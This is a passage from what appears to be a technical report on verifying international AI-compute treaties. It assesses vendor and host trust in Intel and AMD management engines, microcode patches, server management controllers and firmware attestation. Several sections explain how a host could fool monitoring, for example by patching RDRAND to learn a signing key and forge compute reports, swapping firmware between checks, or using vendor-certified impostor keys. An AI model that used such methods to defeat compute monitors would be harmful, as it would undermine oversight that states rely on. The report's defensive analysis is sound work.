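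Intel made a version of the Management Engine with far fewer functions for one government's programme, so treaty parties could reasonably ask for the same, with full documentation and proper testing. Intel had not documented the change, and outsiders learned about it only by reverse-engineering the firmware.

The existing government setting has two weaknesses as a treaty safeguard. It is stored in flash memory, which anyone with the right access to the board can rewrite, so a host could switch it on for an inspection and off again afterwards. It also may not work on current servers. Positive Technologies found that one of me_cleaner's methods fails on the server firmware, so an assessor would need to test the government setting on the exact server model before relying on it.

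### AMD's equivalent

Buying AMD processors does not avoid the problem for a verifier that distrusts US vendors, because AMD is also a US company with a signing key. Since about 2013, AMD has built a Platform Security Processor, now called AMD Secure Technology, into its chips. It is a small Arm processor that starts before the main cores, sets up memory and checks the first firmware. AMD has refused to publish its source code and called allegations of a hardware backdoor "unfounded", according to TweakTown's *AMD responds to hardware backdoor allegations*. Researchers reported serious flaws in 2017 and 2018, although the 2018 ones required an attacker who already had administrator access. In 2019 a Berlin group found the processor's firmware inside ordinary UEFI files, where outsiders could analyse it fairly easily. Some motherboards offer an option to switch the processor off, but Pearson's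 objection applies here too, since owners can limit it but cannot remove it. Intel (2026) counts ten vulnerabilities in AMD platforms and one in its own, but a company's count of its rival's flaws is a weak basis for choosing between them.

### A verdict an assessor could defend

The public evidence supports the view that the engine gives Intel a serious capability, and that its flaws have repeatedly given outsiders some of the same power. It does not support telling a treaty body that Intel has built a deliberate backdoor, because it fits an innocent explanation equally well.

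How a verifier should treat the engine depends on whom it distrusts. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre should give no weight to any report that relies on the engine alone, including one from a TPM that runs inside it. They could give more weight to a separate TPM's record of the engine's firmware, if they have reviewed that firmware version and trust the BIOS that passed its hash to the TPM. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre should worry mainly about a host that exploits old flaws or copies keys, so they should refuse any chip whose boot ROM has a known flaw or whose root keys have been extracted.

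Both sets of inspectors should record the chip generation, confirm that the manufacturer locked the machine and enabled anti-rollback, and copy the engine's firmware from the flash chip at every visit. Intel's free CHIPSEC tool can check the firmware's security settings, but it runs on the host's machine, so reading the flash chip directly gives better evidence. A monitor on the network cable can also detect traffic that the operating system did not send, even if the monitor cannot decrypt it.

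If the DGX B300 has no Management Engine, some other component must do the engine's start-up work, and inspectors should ask the same questions about that component.

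## Judging what a microcode update can alter

Whether or not the DGX B300 has a Management Engine, its two Xeon processors run microcode that Intel can patch. A patch operates below all other software on the main processor and can change how the processor's instructions behave. The operating system, a monitoring program and the tools that inspect them all depend on those instructions.

### How a patch changes an instruction

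A processor breaks each instruction into smaller steps called micro-operations. Fixed circuits do this for simple, common instructions such as addition. For complicated ones, the processor looks up a short program, called microcode, in a read-only memory on the chip.

Nobody can rewrite the read-only memory after manufacture, so the chip also has a small writable memory for patches and a set of registers that divert the processor to them. Each register holds an address in the read-only memory. When the processor reaches that address, it jumps to the patch, which can replace the instruction or do something extra and then return to the original code. Borrello, Easdon and colleagues (2023) examined Goldmont, a low-power Intel design, in *CustomProcessingUnit*. Goldmont's read-only memory holds 7,936 groups of three micro-operations. Its patch memory holds 128 such groups, and the design allows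 64 diversions.

The patch memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the machine has to reload the patch at each start. AMD servers, like Intel's, can load it from the system firmware or from the operating system. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, call loading from the firmware a cold update and loading from the operating system a hot update.

A Goldmont processor first copies the patch into a part of its cache that ordinary software cannot read. It checks that the patch is meant for its model and has a security version no lower than that of the patch already loaded. It then compares a hash of the public key in the patch file with a value fixed in the chip, decrypts the patch and verifies Intel's signature. Borrello and colleagues looked for a way to get an unauthorised patch past these checks and found none. However, the version check seems weaker than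 anti-rollback fuses because it relies on the loaded patch, which a restart clears.

### What researchers have made patches do

In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2017), Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues wrote their own patches for AMD's K8 and K10 processors. AMD released these processors between 2003 and 2013, and they did not check patches for signatures. One patch counted how often the processor ran its division instruction. Another hid a trojan in that instruction. Division worked normally until a program divided one particular number by another, and then the processor began running commands that an attacker had hidden in a web page. The researchers also made a different instruction give wrong answers for chosen inputs, which could expose the private key of a sound encryption program. AMD began protecting patches with strong cryptography in 2011, but only on newer designs.

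The division trojan shows why testing cannot prove that a patch is safe. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2⁶⁴ pairs, and an inspector who tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to test them all.

Intel signs and encrypts its microcode patches, so researchers had to find another way to read and change the microcode. In work published from 2020 on, Ermolov and colleagues used a flaw in the Management Engine to put Goldmont chips into a debugging mode meant for Intel's own engineers. They read out the microcode and later released a tool for decrypting Intel's updates for these chips. Borrello and colleagues then built software that could trace and rewrite the microcode on a Goldmont chip. In one demonstration, they made the random-number instruction return the words "Hello World!". Intel has since patched the Management Engine flaw, and none of this work broke Intel's signature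 check.

The same flaw on Intel's Skylake and Kaby Lake processors unlocked only the engine, not the main cores. A verifier therefore cannot count on being able to read Intel's patches for a server Xeon. Software distributors are little help either. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56161* page says the company can see almost nothing of what is inside microcode files and mostly just passes them on.

The most serious finding for AI servers is EntrySign, which Rizzo, Janke and colleagues at Google discovered in AMD's Zen processors. The hash function in AMD's signature check was CMAC, which is meant for parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can construct a second file with the same hash. Every chip needs the key to check patches, so extracting it from one chip exposes all the others that share it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's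 explanation that, from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4, AMD used an example key printed in a NIST publication. The researchers could therefore write any patch and make it match a signature that AMD had issued for a different one.

Google tested its demonstration patch on the EPYC 7B13 server processor and a laptop processor. AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected products in April 2025. AMD's fix replaces the weak hash function, and the chip's secure processor installs the new check before the main cores can load a patch. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) page, a complete fix requires new system firmware from the server's maker, not just an operating system update.

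An attacker needs administrator rights on the physical machine to use EntrySign, and in treaty verification the host has those rights on every server it owns. The host of a Chinese data centre could have changed the microcode without AMD's help, while American inspectors there might have assumed that only AMD could change it. Google published the flaw 131 days after reporting it to AMD. A state that learned of such a flaw during a similar gap could exploit it while its rival still trusted the chip.

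### From one instruction to a forged report

Google's demonstration patch changed RDRAND, the instruction that programs use to get a random number from the processor, so that it always returned 4. The patch also marked each number as invalid so that correctly written software would reject it, whereas a malicious patch would mark the numbers as valid.

Suppose a monitoring program on a server's main processor signs a weekly report of how much computation the host has used. When the program is first installed, it takes a random number d from RDRAND as its private signing key and sends the matching public key to the verifier. Normally d could have about 2²⁵⁶ values, so nobody could guess it. If RDRAND returns only 4s, the host knows d without looking inside the program. It can then forge a report that shows a training run under the cap, sign it with d, and pass the verifier's signature check.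 The program's code has not changed, so its measurement still matches the reference value.

An inspector would soon notice a random-number generator that always returned 4. A subtler patch could encrypt a counter with a secret key and return the result. The output would pass statistical tests, but whoever wrote the patch could reproduce it.

Creating the key on another device does not fully solve the problem. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, needs a new secret random number k for every signature. If z is the hash of the report, n a fixed public number and (r, s) the signature, then

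s = (z + r·d) / k mod n, so d = (s·k − z) / r mod n.

Every value on the right-hand side of the equation except k is public, so anyone who can predict k for a single report can calculate the private key. Some versions of the scheme avoid this by deriving k from the private key and the message, and a verifier should require one of them.

A restart removes the patch, but if the program keeps using a key it created while the patch was loaded, the host can go on forging reports. RDRAND will have returned to normal by then, so inspectors who examine the processor will find nothing wrong. Mixing RDRAND's output with other sources of randomness helps, although a program in a virtual machine has few sources that the host does not control. It is safer to create the key and sign the reports in a separate device that both sides have examined, though the patch could still alter the count before it reaches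 that device.

Unintentional bugs can also weaken random number generation. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists a separate AMD flaw, rated low severity, in which incomplete cleanup after loading a patch could let a privileged attacker make RDRAND's output less random.

### What AMD's attestation can still prove

AMD sells SEV-SNP, a technology for customers who do not trust the operator of the machine they rent. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key the operator never has and produces attestation reports about what that virtual machine loaded at launch. A treaty verifier might want to use SEV-SNP to run its monitoring program on the host's servers.

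*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists AMD's microcode among the things that users of the technology have to trust. AMD accepts in its bulletin on EntrySign that a malicious patch could destroy the secrecy and integrity of a protected virtual machine. The attestation report could still look normal, because the secure processor measures the program at launch and signs the result, while the patch changes how the main cores run the program afterwards.

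AMD does include the microcode version in the report, and it ties the signing key to the versions of the chip's firmware and microcode. Each chip has a secret root seed, S₂₅₅, and computes a chain of further seeds:

Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ).

Firmware with security version v receives a value based on Sᵥ. It can derive the seeds for older versions by hashing, but it cannot reverse the hash to derive the seeds for newer ones. The chip repeats this process for each layer of updatable code, including the microcode. A machine running old code should therefore be unable to sign a report showing that it is running newer code.

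After EntrySign, AMD published minimum version numbers that customers should look for in their reports. For example, the SEV firmware version should be at least 0x18 on Milan EPYC processors and 0x17 on the next generation, Genoa. Asad and colleagues explain that a newer report format also records which fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now.

Attestation reports from Milan processors can no longer support this check. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from a Milan processor using software alone, which let them forge a valid report for any firmware version. A host could do the same on its own Milan servers, leave EntrySign unfixed and send the verifier reports that show the fix in place. A later update cannot make an extracted seed secret again. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a verifier should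 refuse attestation from Milan but does not yet have reason from this attack to refuse it from newer chips.

### What limits a malicious patch

The small patch memory limits what an update can change, especially since a malicious patch may have to share it with the vendor's genuine fixes. But useful changes can be short. Borrello and colleagues' patch for attaching a cryptographic code to a memory address took 54 micro-operations, about a seventh of Goldmont's patch memory.

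Koppe and colleagues could divert only the complicated instructions that use microcode, and they did not know whether the simple ones could be diverted. The inventory's warning that microcode could falsify "any hash or count" is therefore a cautious upper limit. It is still the right assumption, because Koppe and colleagues' division counter also read and wrote main memory, and a patch to one common instruction might do the same to change a number that other instructions had calculated correctly.

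Because the patch disappears at each restart, the host has to keep a copy somewhere. Inspectors can look for it in the system firmware and the operating system's files, but the host could load it from a removable disk and restart the server before they arrive. According to AMD's bulletin, one of the company's firmware updates for EntrySign blocks hot-loading of microcode. Verifiers should prefer this update where it is available, since it leaves the system firmware as the only place to check.

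Inspectors can also read the microcode version number from the processor, but a malicious patch could probably falsify it. On Intel processors, software runs the CPUID instruction before reading the version number, and Borrello and colleagues give CPUID as an example of an instruction that uses microcode. The expected version number is therefore only weak evidence that the microcode is unaltered, though an unexpected one is a good reason to investigate.

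### Why a verifier cannot simply refuse patches

AMD's fix for EntrySign was partly a microcode update. If a treaty had frozen AMD's microcode in autumn 2024 to prevent tampering by the vendor, it would have left this flaw in place, and the host could still have changed the microcode. Shen and Qin list other flaws that AMD has fixed in the same way. One of them, CacheWarp, let an attacker return parts of a protected virtual machine to an earlier state, which could be enough to undo a count of training runs.

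The parties could review each patch before the host installs it, but for current server processors they would need the vendor to supply a decrypted copy and explain what it changes. They would also need a way to confirm that the encrypted file they approve contains the same code as the copy they reviewed.

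## Judging the remote management controllers in AI servers

Even if both sides reviewed every microcode patch, an operator could change much of a server's other firmware over the network through its baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is the server counterpart to Intel's AMT.

### What a BMC can do without the server's software

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference talk on flaws in these controllers, reports that a BMC runs whenever the server has mains power. With one login, an operator can use the server's keyboard and screen, switch it on and off, install firmware, or attach a disk image over the network and start the server from it. Switching the server off and on resets its GPUs, which ends whatever they were computing. The operating system may detect a restart or a new disk, but not who ordered it.

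Some BMCs can also read the server's main memory. In 2019 researchers used HPE's iLO 4 controller to read encryption keys from a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked. Moore says such access is harder on Supermicro boards, where the server's memory-protection settings can block it. Inspectors of a DGX B300 should record those settings, because NVIDIA's guides do not make clear what access that server's BMC has to main memory.

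The BMC also exchanges messages with the network cards, power supplies and GPU board over an internal bus. According to Moore, nothing on this bus checks who sent a message, and some BMC software mishandles malformed messages from these parts. Bad firmware in a power supply could therefore offer a way into the BMC, so power supplies deserve more attention than their low place in the inventory suggests.

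### The second controller on the GPU board

AI servers often have two such controllers. In NVIDIA's DGX H100 and H200, the BMC is on the motherboard tray and a second controller, the HMC, is on the GPU tray, according to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*. The BMC passes firmware packages on to the HMC. On Lenovo's version of a newer NVIDIA system, the GB300 NVL72, an HMC update automatically includes new firmware for the processors and GPUs.

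NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* shows that one BMC password is enough to update the DGX B300's GPUs, NVSwitches, FPGA and even the tray's external roots of trust. If those parts check signatures properly, the password holder cannot install their own firmware, but can choose which NVIDIA-signed version the parts run and when. The HMC cannot be assumed safer than the BMC, because NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced fixes for security problems in both.

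### Who writes the code and who signs it

Several companies usually contribute to a BMC. Taiwan's ASPEED designs many of the chips, and the US firmware company AMI sells BMC software called MegaRAC. Ars Technica's *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* lists AMD, Arm, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Supermicro and Qualcomm among the companies whose servers use MegaRAC. The server maker adapts the software and normally signs the finished image. The operator decides when to install the image but usually doesn't sign anything.

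An AI server from Dell or Lenovo therefore depends on at least two signers, the server maker for the BMC and NVIDIA for the GPU tray. Fixes also have to pass through each supplier in the chain. Greenbone reported that after AMI patched a serious flaw in March 2025, HPE and Lenovo had to issue their own updates. Operators then had to install them.

OpenBMC is an open-source alternative to MegaRAC. Moore thinks it "appears to be the future" and names Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and the Chinese company H3C among its users. Rival states could all read its source code, whereas they would need AMI's permission to read MegaRAC's. But server makers add their own code and sign the result, so inspectors would also have to show that the shipped image matches the published source. They would also have a lot of code to review. Matrosov and Pagani (2026), in *Broken Trust*, count 8.9 million lines of C in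 a BMC's software, against 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel.

OpenBMC has also had serious bugs, even though its code is open. In 2021 Google researchers found a flaw in its login code with a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. In September 2026 *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), by a researcher at the security company runZero, disclosed further critical flaws that let attackers bypass OpenBMC's login or gain higher privileges. OpenBMC is still the better choice for treaty hardware, mainly because both sides can check a fix for themselves.

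### The record so far

The table lists the main public cases. Severity scores run from 0 to 10. The Hacker News (2025) reported the September 2025 scores. The Cisco and IBM rows draw on Network World's *Cisco fixes critical IMC auth bypass present in many products* (2026) and a notice from IBM (2026).

| Case | Date | Makers affected | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLOBleed, malware inside the controller | Reported December 2021 | HPE (iLO 4) | No score, as it is malware |
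| Login bypass in MegaRAC (CVE-2024-54085) | Disclosed March 2025 | AMI and makers that use its code | 10.0 |
| Faulty signature check (CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198) | September 2025 | Supermicro | 6.6 and 6.4 |
| The same check after the fix (CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007) | Patched January 2026 | Supermicro | 7.2 |
| Login bypass (CVE-2026-20093) | April 2026 | Cisco | Critical |
| Flaw in OpenBMC's update process (CVE-2026-18849) | August 2026 | IBM | 6.8 |
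| Moore's 123 findings | August 2026 | 31 makers | 9 critical, 14 high |

The Tehran security company Amnpardaz discovered iLOBleed, which attackers had used to wipe the servers of Iranian organisations, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, though SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* says the malware's sophistication points to a state-level group. The malware survived when the operating system was reinstalled because it was stored in the controller's own flash memory. Hulshof's *DIVD-2021-00039* describes how it also blocked firmware updates while showing the administrator a fake upgrade. An inspector who queries a BMC's firmware version therefore learns nothing if the BMC is compromised. HPE (2022) says it patched the underlying flaw in 2017, so the victims were running firmware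 four years out of date.

The MegaRAC flaw let anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface bypass the login. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 and gave federal agencies until 16 July to act. Eclypsium, which found the flaw, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC flaw on that list. Since the DGX B300 appears to run AMI's code, an inspector should ask NVIDIA which MegaRAC version its firmware is based on and whether that firmware includes the fix.

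Supermicro's BMCs were supposed to accept only firmware that Supermicro had signed. In January 2025 the company patched a flaw in that check. In *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025) reported that the security company Binarly had bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro issued two more patches, and Binarly bypassed both. On one board, Binarly's altered code ran whether or not the root-of-trust feature was on.

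The January 2026 patches seem to have worked. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reviewed them for two boards and concluded that they fix the vulnerability, but had two reservations. Supermicro kept the same signing keys, and on one board it put the new check in the ordinary part of the BMC's software, where someone who already controls the BMC might be able to skip it.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matters most in a treaty. The Supermicro flaws score lower partly because an attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC, but a treaty host already has those rights, just as it has the access EntrySign requires. A verifier should therefore worry more about the Supermicro flaws than the MegaRAC one, though a host that fears outsiders should put the MegaRAC flaw first.

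Moore's findings suggest that many more flaws remain. The team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 makers and spent a month examining them with AI models, which processed 38 billion tokens. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, affecting three makers' software, do not. Moore estimates that these chains raise the share of internet-facing management devices that an attacker could take over without a password from 2.0% to 22.9%. Kerner (2026) adds in *Out of band, out of mind* that some of the exposed machines hold GPU hardware worth a million dollars. Most of the flaws had no patch in August 2026. Any state with similar AI models could run the same search and keep the results secret.

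Buying from another country would not avoid the problem. Dell and H3C had the most findings, with 12 each, and Huawei and Supermicro had nine each, though the counts also depend on how closely the team looked at each maker. None of the flaws in the table shows that a vendor planted a backdoor. Moore calls BMCs a "sanctioned backdoor", but means the access they give by design.

### What a bad BMC could do to verification

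A GPU signs its own attestation reports. As long as its key stays inside the GPU, a compromised BMC cannot forge them, but it can interfere in other ways.

A remote management controller can stop reports from arriving. This may be hard to tell from an ordinary fault. For example, NVIDIA once fixed a bug that occasionally left the BMC unable to detect the HMC after the BMC restarted. The parties should agree in advance how many missing reports will trigger a visit.

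It can also swap firmware between checks, for example by installing an older NVIDIA-signed version with a known flaw, if anti-rollback allows it, and restoring the approved one later. Random checks make this risky. If checks come at random, on average r times a day, and the bad firmware runs for t days, the chance that no check falls in that period is

P = e^(−rt).

With one check a day and a five-day swap, P is about 0.7%. But the formula assumes that the BMC gets no warning of a check. If the request travels through the BMC, the BMC could delay it while restoring the approved firmware. Each request should therefore contain a fresh random number, so that the BMC can't reply with an old report, and set a deadline shorter than the time the server needs to restart.

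Finally, a BMC can carry commands in from outside, which mainly threatens the host. A foreign party with access could shut servers down, or slow them without anyone noticing. Moore found that six makers' firmware lists a command for changing AMD processor settings, including the power limit, as open to ordinary user accounts. An operator might mistake the slowdown from a lower power limit for a cooling problem. Moore's talk does not establish whether every device enforces the listed access level.

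### What an assessor should ask for, and what it costs

Isolating the management network protects the host from outsiders, including a foreign vendor. It protects the verifier much less, because the host can reach the BMC from inside the server. OpenBMC treats commands from the server's operating system as coming from an administrator unless the operator turns on a filter. NVIDIA offers a setting on the DGX H100 and H200 that limits or hides this route, but the host could change it back after an inspection.

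**The BMC should be on a separate network.** Many servers let the BMC share the main network port. Kerner reports that a BMC whose settings reset can pick up an address on whatever network that port connects to. Inspectors should ask for a dedicated port, confirm that sharing is off and check again at each visit, since an administrator can turn sharing back on with one command. Moore also recommends giving each BMC its own network segment, disabling IPMI, the older protocol for controlling BMCs, and using its replacement, Redfish. IPMI's specification requires a BMC to send data derived from the password to anyone who starts a login, so a patch cannot fully fix the problem. In a May 2026 scan that BTW Media described, 24,650 of 36,872 exposed IPMI endpoints sent this data.

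The operator pays for an extra cable and switch port per server and has to replace any tools that depend on IPMI, including the program that NVIDIA's instructions use to restart the DGX B300 after an update. The software that manages the servers needs protection too. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in one such program that let some users send commands directly to a server's BMC.

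The parties could log BMC traffic with a recorder that both have examined, placed where all the BMC cables meet. Redfish normally encrypts its traffic, but firmware packages are large, so the size and timing of a transfer should reveal most updates. The recorder would miss an update that the host installs from its operating system. The operator pays for equipment, storage and staff, and also gives up some secrecy, because a rival can see from the log how often machines fail and when staff restart them.

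**Checking the BMC with an independent chip** is the most useful step for a verifier that distrusts the host. On the switch tray of its GB200 system, NVIDIA sends BMC updates through an external root of trust, which can also attest to the BMC's firmware. Chinese inspectors would gain little from this, because NVIDIA probably signs the code for both chips. They would need a chip reviewed by both sides that reads the BMC's flash memory directly. The operator would need a redesigned board or an add-on for every server, and each BMC update would have to wait until the parties agreed on a new reference value. Reading the flash chip by hand during inspections is cheaper, but it takes the server out of service and shows only what the chip holds that day.

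**Unplugging the BMC's network cable** keeps outsiders from reaching the BMC unless they first break into the server itself. But a technician then has to visit the machine for every forced restart and for many repairs. Security fixes would also slow down, because NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its update tool lists the BMC, GPU and FPGA firmware of its Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell servers as updatable through the management interface but not from the operating system. An operator with tens of thousands of GPU servers would probably refuse. Unplugging is more realistic for the much smaller number of servers that collect and store verification data, which staff would rarely need to restart.

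## Deciding what a firmware attestation proves

Inspectors can read flash chips by hand on a few machines, but a verifier monitoring thousands of servers needs evidence it can collect remotely, and attestation is the standard way to get it. A vendor that can sign malicious firmware may also be able to make that firmware pass attestation, depending on who controls the inputs to the check.

### The check in symbols

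*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three tests for an attestation report. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the measurement with a list it trusts, and confirms that the report is fresh.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The vendor's public key for checking device certificates |
| pk, sk | The device's own public and secret keys |
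| c | The device certificate, which is the vendor's signature on pk |
| n | The challenge, a random number that the verifier picks for this one report |
| m | The measurement that the device reports |
| s | The device's signature on n and m together, Sign(sk, n ‖ m) |
| R | The set of reference values |

The verifier accepts the report only if all of these hold:

- Certificate test: Verify(V, pk, c) = true
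- Signature test: Verify(pk, n ‖ m, s) = true, where n is the challenge the verifier has just sent
- List test: m ∈ R

None of these confirms that m is the hash of the code the device is running. The verifier relies on the device's measuring code for that.

On Monday, the inspectors review F₁, the firmware of the monitoring device that counts computation, and compute a hash that begins 9f2c. They make this the only value in R. Early on Tuesday, before the vendor's update, the verifier sends a random 256-bit challenge that begins 5d81. The device's boot ROM hashed F₁ when the device last started, so m begins 9f2c. The device signs the challenge and m together, then returns pk, c, m and s. The verifier confirms that the vendor certified pk, that s covers both the challenge it sent and m, and that m is in R, so it accepts the report.

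The challenge prevents the host from replaying this report after the update, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have produced the values in a report long before it signed them. A device that has run for six months could sign today's challenge alongside a six-month-old measurement m. Code that it loaded in the meantime, such as a microcode patch from the operating system, might not appear in the report.

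### Four cases

**Case A: the vendor supplies R.** This is the normal arrangement. Birkholz and colleagues describe the manufacturer as the typical source of both reference values and the statements that vouch for a device. If the vendor signs a malicious build, F₂, and adds H(F₂) to its published list, the device correctly reports H(F₂) and the report passes. The verifier learns which build is running but not what it does.

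Some verifiers accept any firmware version above a minimum, as AMD advised its customers to do after EntrySign. This rule keeps out old, flawed firmware, but it has the same effect as a vendor's list because it lets in every future build, including ones that nobody outside the vendor has seen.

The vendor takes a risk in case A because the listed hash leaves a record. A verifier can ask for the code behind every entry and refuse any entry the vendor will not explain.

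**In Case B, the verifier chooses R, and no update can change the measuring code.** R contains only H(F₁), and the measuring code is in the boot ROM. The device still accepts F₂ because the vendor signed it, but the ROM code hashes F₂ and reports H(F₂). That hash is not in R, so the verifier rejects the report.

This protection creates extra work for the verifier, because a legitimate security fix also changes m and someone has to review each release before adding it to R. If a review takes six weeks, the host must either run unpatched devices during that time or fail its checks. If reviewers missed a flaw in F₁, F₁ stays on the approved list with that flaw.

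**Case C: an update can change the measuring code, or something beneath it.** The vendor's update includes new measuring code that reports H(F₁) whatever the device is running. The device signs that value with its genuine key, and the report passes even though the verifier itself chose R. Controlling a layer beneath the measuring code can achieve the same result, as with EntrySign's microcode patches.

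Birkholz and colleagues say that the code under measurement should not be able to tamper with the code that measures it. Even a flawless TPM depends on the BIOS code that supplies its measurements, which has had weaknesses in ordinary products. In *BIOS Chronomancy*, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues examined the code that takes the first measurement on a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop and found it did not meet the requirements for that role.

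**Case D: the vendor certifies an impostor.** The vendor creates a new key pair on an ordinary computer, signs a certificate for it and gives the secret key to the host. The host can then answer any challenge with any m, without involving the real monitoring device. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, states that nothing in the design of remote attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid reports together. It adds that this does not necessarily let them read data inside a genuine machine that is already running. That limit does little to help a treaty verifier, since a false report is enough to hide a violation.

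The vendor may not need a false certificate, because it may already have the device's key. Flashbots explains that manufacturers commonly generate this key outside the chip and then burn it into fuses, so whoever generates it can keep a copy.

A verifier can deal with false certificates by replacing the certificate test with a list of its own:

pk ∈ K,

where K is the set of public keys that inspectors recorded from devices they examined. A copied key would still pass, so the chip should also generate its key internally. Flashbots points out that if the chip does this late, for example when the operator receives it, the companies that handled it earlier are less of a threat. In a treaty, the chip could generate its key in front of both sides' inspectors.

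| Case | Who chooses R? | Can an update change the measuring code unnoticed? | Can the vendor obtain an accepted key? | Does the malicious build pass? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vendor | No | No | Yes | The verifier reviews and lists each build |
| B | Verifier | No | No | No | None needed, but every honest update needs a review |
| C | Verifier | Yes | No | Yes | Fix the measuring code, and everything beneath it, at manufacture |
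| D | Verifier | No | Yes | Yes | Record keys at inspection and generate them inside the chip |

The claim that "attestation cannot detect vendor-signed malware" is true if the vendor can do at least one of the following:

- get the malware's hash into R, or get the verifier to accept builds it has not reviewed
- change the measuring code, or something beneath it, without changing m
- obtain a secret key whose public half the verifier accepts
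- run the malware without the device measuring it, for example by loading it after start-up.

If the vendor cannot do any of these, the claim is false for any update the vendor signs after the inspection. It remains true for malware that was already in F₁ when the reviewers approved it, because attestation detects changes to code, and only a review can establish whether the code is harmful.

### How DICE ties a device's identity to its code

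In the basic scheme, a device has one key and signs whatever value the measuring code supplies. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) makes the key depend on the code. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes DICE for components without a TPM in *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024). Such components could include a small monitoring device. Google's phone operating system, Android, has adopted DICE (Android, *Device Identifier Composition Engine*).

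Each device holds a Unique Device Secret (UDS), typically in fuses. At every reset, DICE hashes the first code that will run after it and computes

CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(first code)).

The result, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI), is also secret. DICE then blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset, passes the CDI to the first code and starts that code, which uses the CDI to derive the device's signing keys. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) describes a version in which the first code derives two key pairs. The first pair identifies the device and its first code, and the second also depends on the next layer of firmware. The device signs reports with the second pair, which the first pair certifies.

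Suppose the inspectors record the monitoring device's public key, and an update later replaces the first code. The device now computes a different CDI and derives different keys. The new code can still report the old m, but it cannot sign with the old key because it cannot calculate the old CDI. That calculation requires the UDS, and DICE blocked access to the UDS before the new code started. The verifier rejects the report because it is signed with an unfamiliar key.

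DICE therefore fixes case C when the update changes the first code or anything that code measures, but not when the update changes DICE itself. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) reported that the standard did not allow updatable software to compute the CDI. The 2024 version allows it if the manufacturer controls the update process, because makers of complicated parts, such as CPUs and BMCs, may need to fix problems after sale. Such an update normally leaves the CDI the same, and the Trusted Computing Group writes that these updates "must be inherently trusted". A verifier that distrusts the manufacturer then faces case C again, so it should ask for immutable DICE and not accept "supports DICE" on a data sheet.

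Case A also remains possible, because the vendor can publish the new identities as approved ones. Case D does too, because the manufacturer may know the UDS, depending on how it was installed, according to the Trusted Computing Group. Anyone with the UDS and a copy of F₁ can calculate the old CDI from the formula above and derive the device's keys on a laptop.

DICE has a further weakness while the device is running. Hristozov and colleagues showed on a small microcontroller that malware arriving after start-up can keep a valid key and still pass attestation after later restarts. A vendor could exploit this by leaving an innocent-looking bug in F₁ that exposes the CDI, then signing an F₂ that uses the saved CDI. Reviewers of F₁ should therefore check that it erases the CDI as soon as it has derived its keys, as the standard recommends.

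Legitimate updates also take more work under DICE. If a treaty covers 10,000 monitoring devices, one fix to the first code means the verifier must record 10,000 new public keys. A designer can reduce this work by putting the first code in ROM, which the standard allows, so that ordinary updates change only the keys derived for later layers. The first layer can then certify those new keys without another visit from inspectors.

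### Firmware that measures itself

Baker and colleagues consider case C for AI chips. They warn that under secure boot "firmware attests to itself", so malicious firmware might conceal what it is. They compare it to a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable code) that hides its own trojan. They propose taking some chips apart and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part with the first-stage bootloader.

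The scan gives the verifier a measurement that does not depend on the device's own code. But taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can scan only a sample. They can infer a good deal about the remaining chips from a random sample if the bootloader is in ROM, but if it is in rewritable memory, a targeted update could alter other chips and leave the sampled ones unchanged. Scanning therefore works best on code that updates cannot change, which is also the code that case B depends on.

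### Creating reference values together

For case A, Baker and colleagues suggest that the host and the verifier create R jointly. The two sides would emulate a start-up that follows the rules and record the measurements it produces. The emulation would run on technology that keeps each side's data private, such as confidential computing. The verifier would get reference values it helped produce, without seeing the host's private code.

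Both sides need this arrangement only when the measurements cover something secret. If the monitoring device runs firmware that both sides may read, each can hash the file on its own computer and compare results. An AI server is harder to check this way because its measurements may cover the host's own software as well as the vendor's firmware.

The machine that runs the emulation also has a vendor. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that privacy-preserving technology is secure only on hardware that the verifier has other reasons to trust. The parties could use a small computer that both have inspected and keep under joint guard, which is far easier than securing every server in a data centre. Even then, joint reference values only establish which build both sides mean, not whether a vendor's closed firmware inside that build is harmless.

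### Showing that firmware stays in place between checks

An accepted attestation report describes a device at one moment at best. Birkholz and colleagues note that the device can change immediately after producing the report. Baker and colleagues list several ways to cover the time between checks, but these methods differ in how well they work against a vendor.

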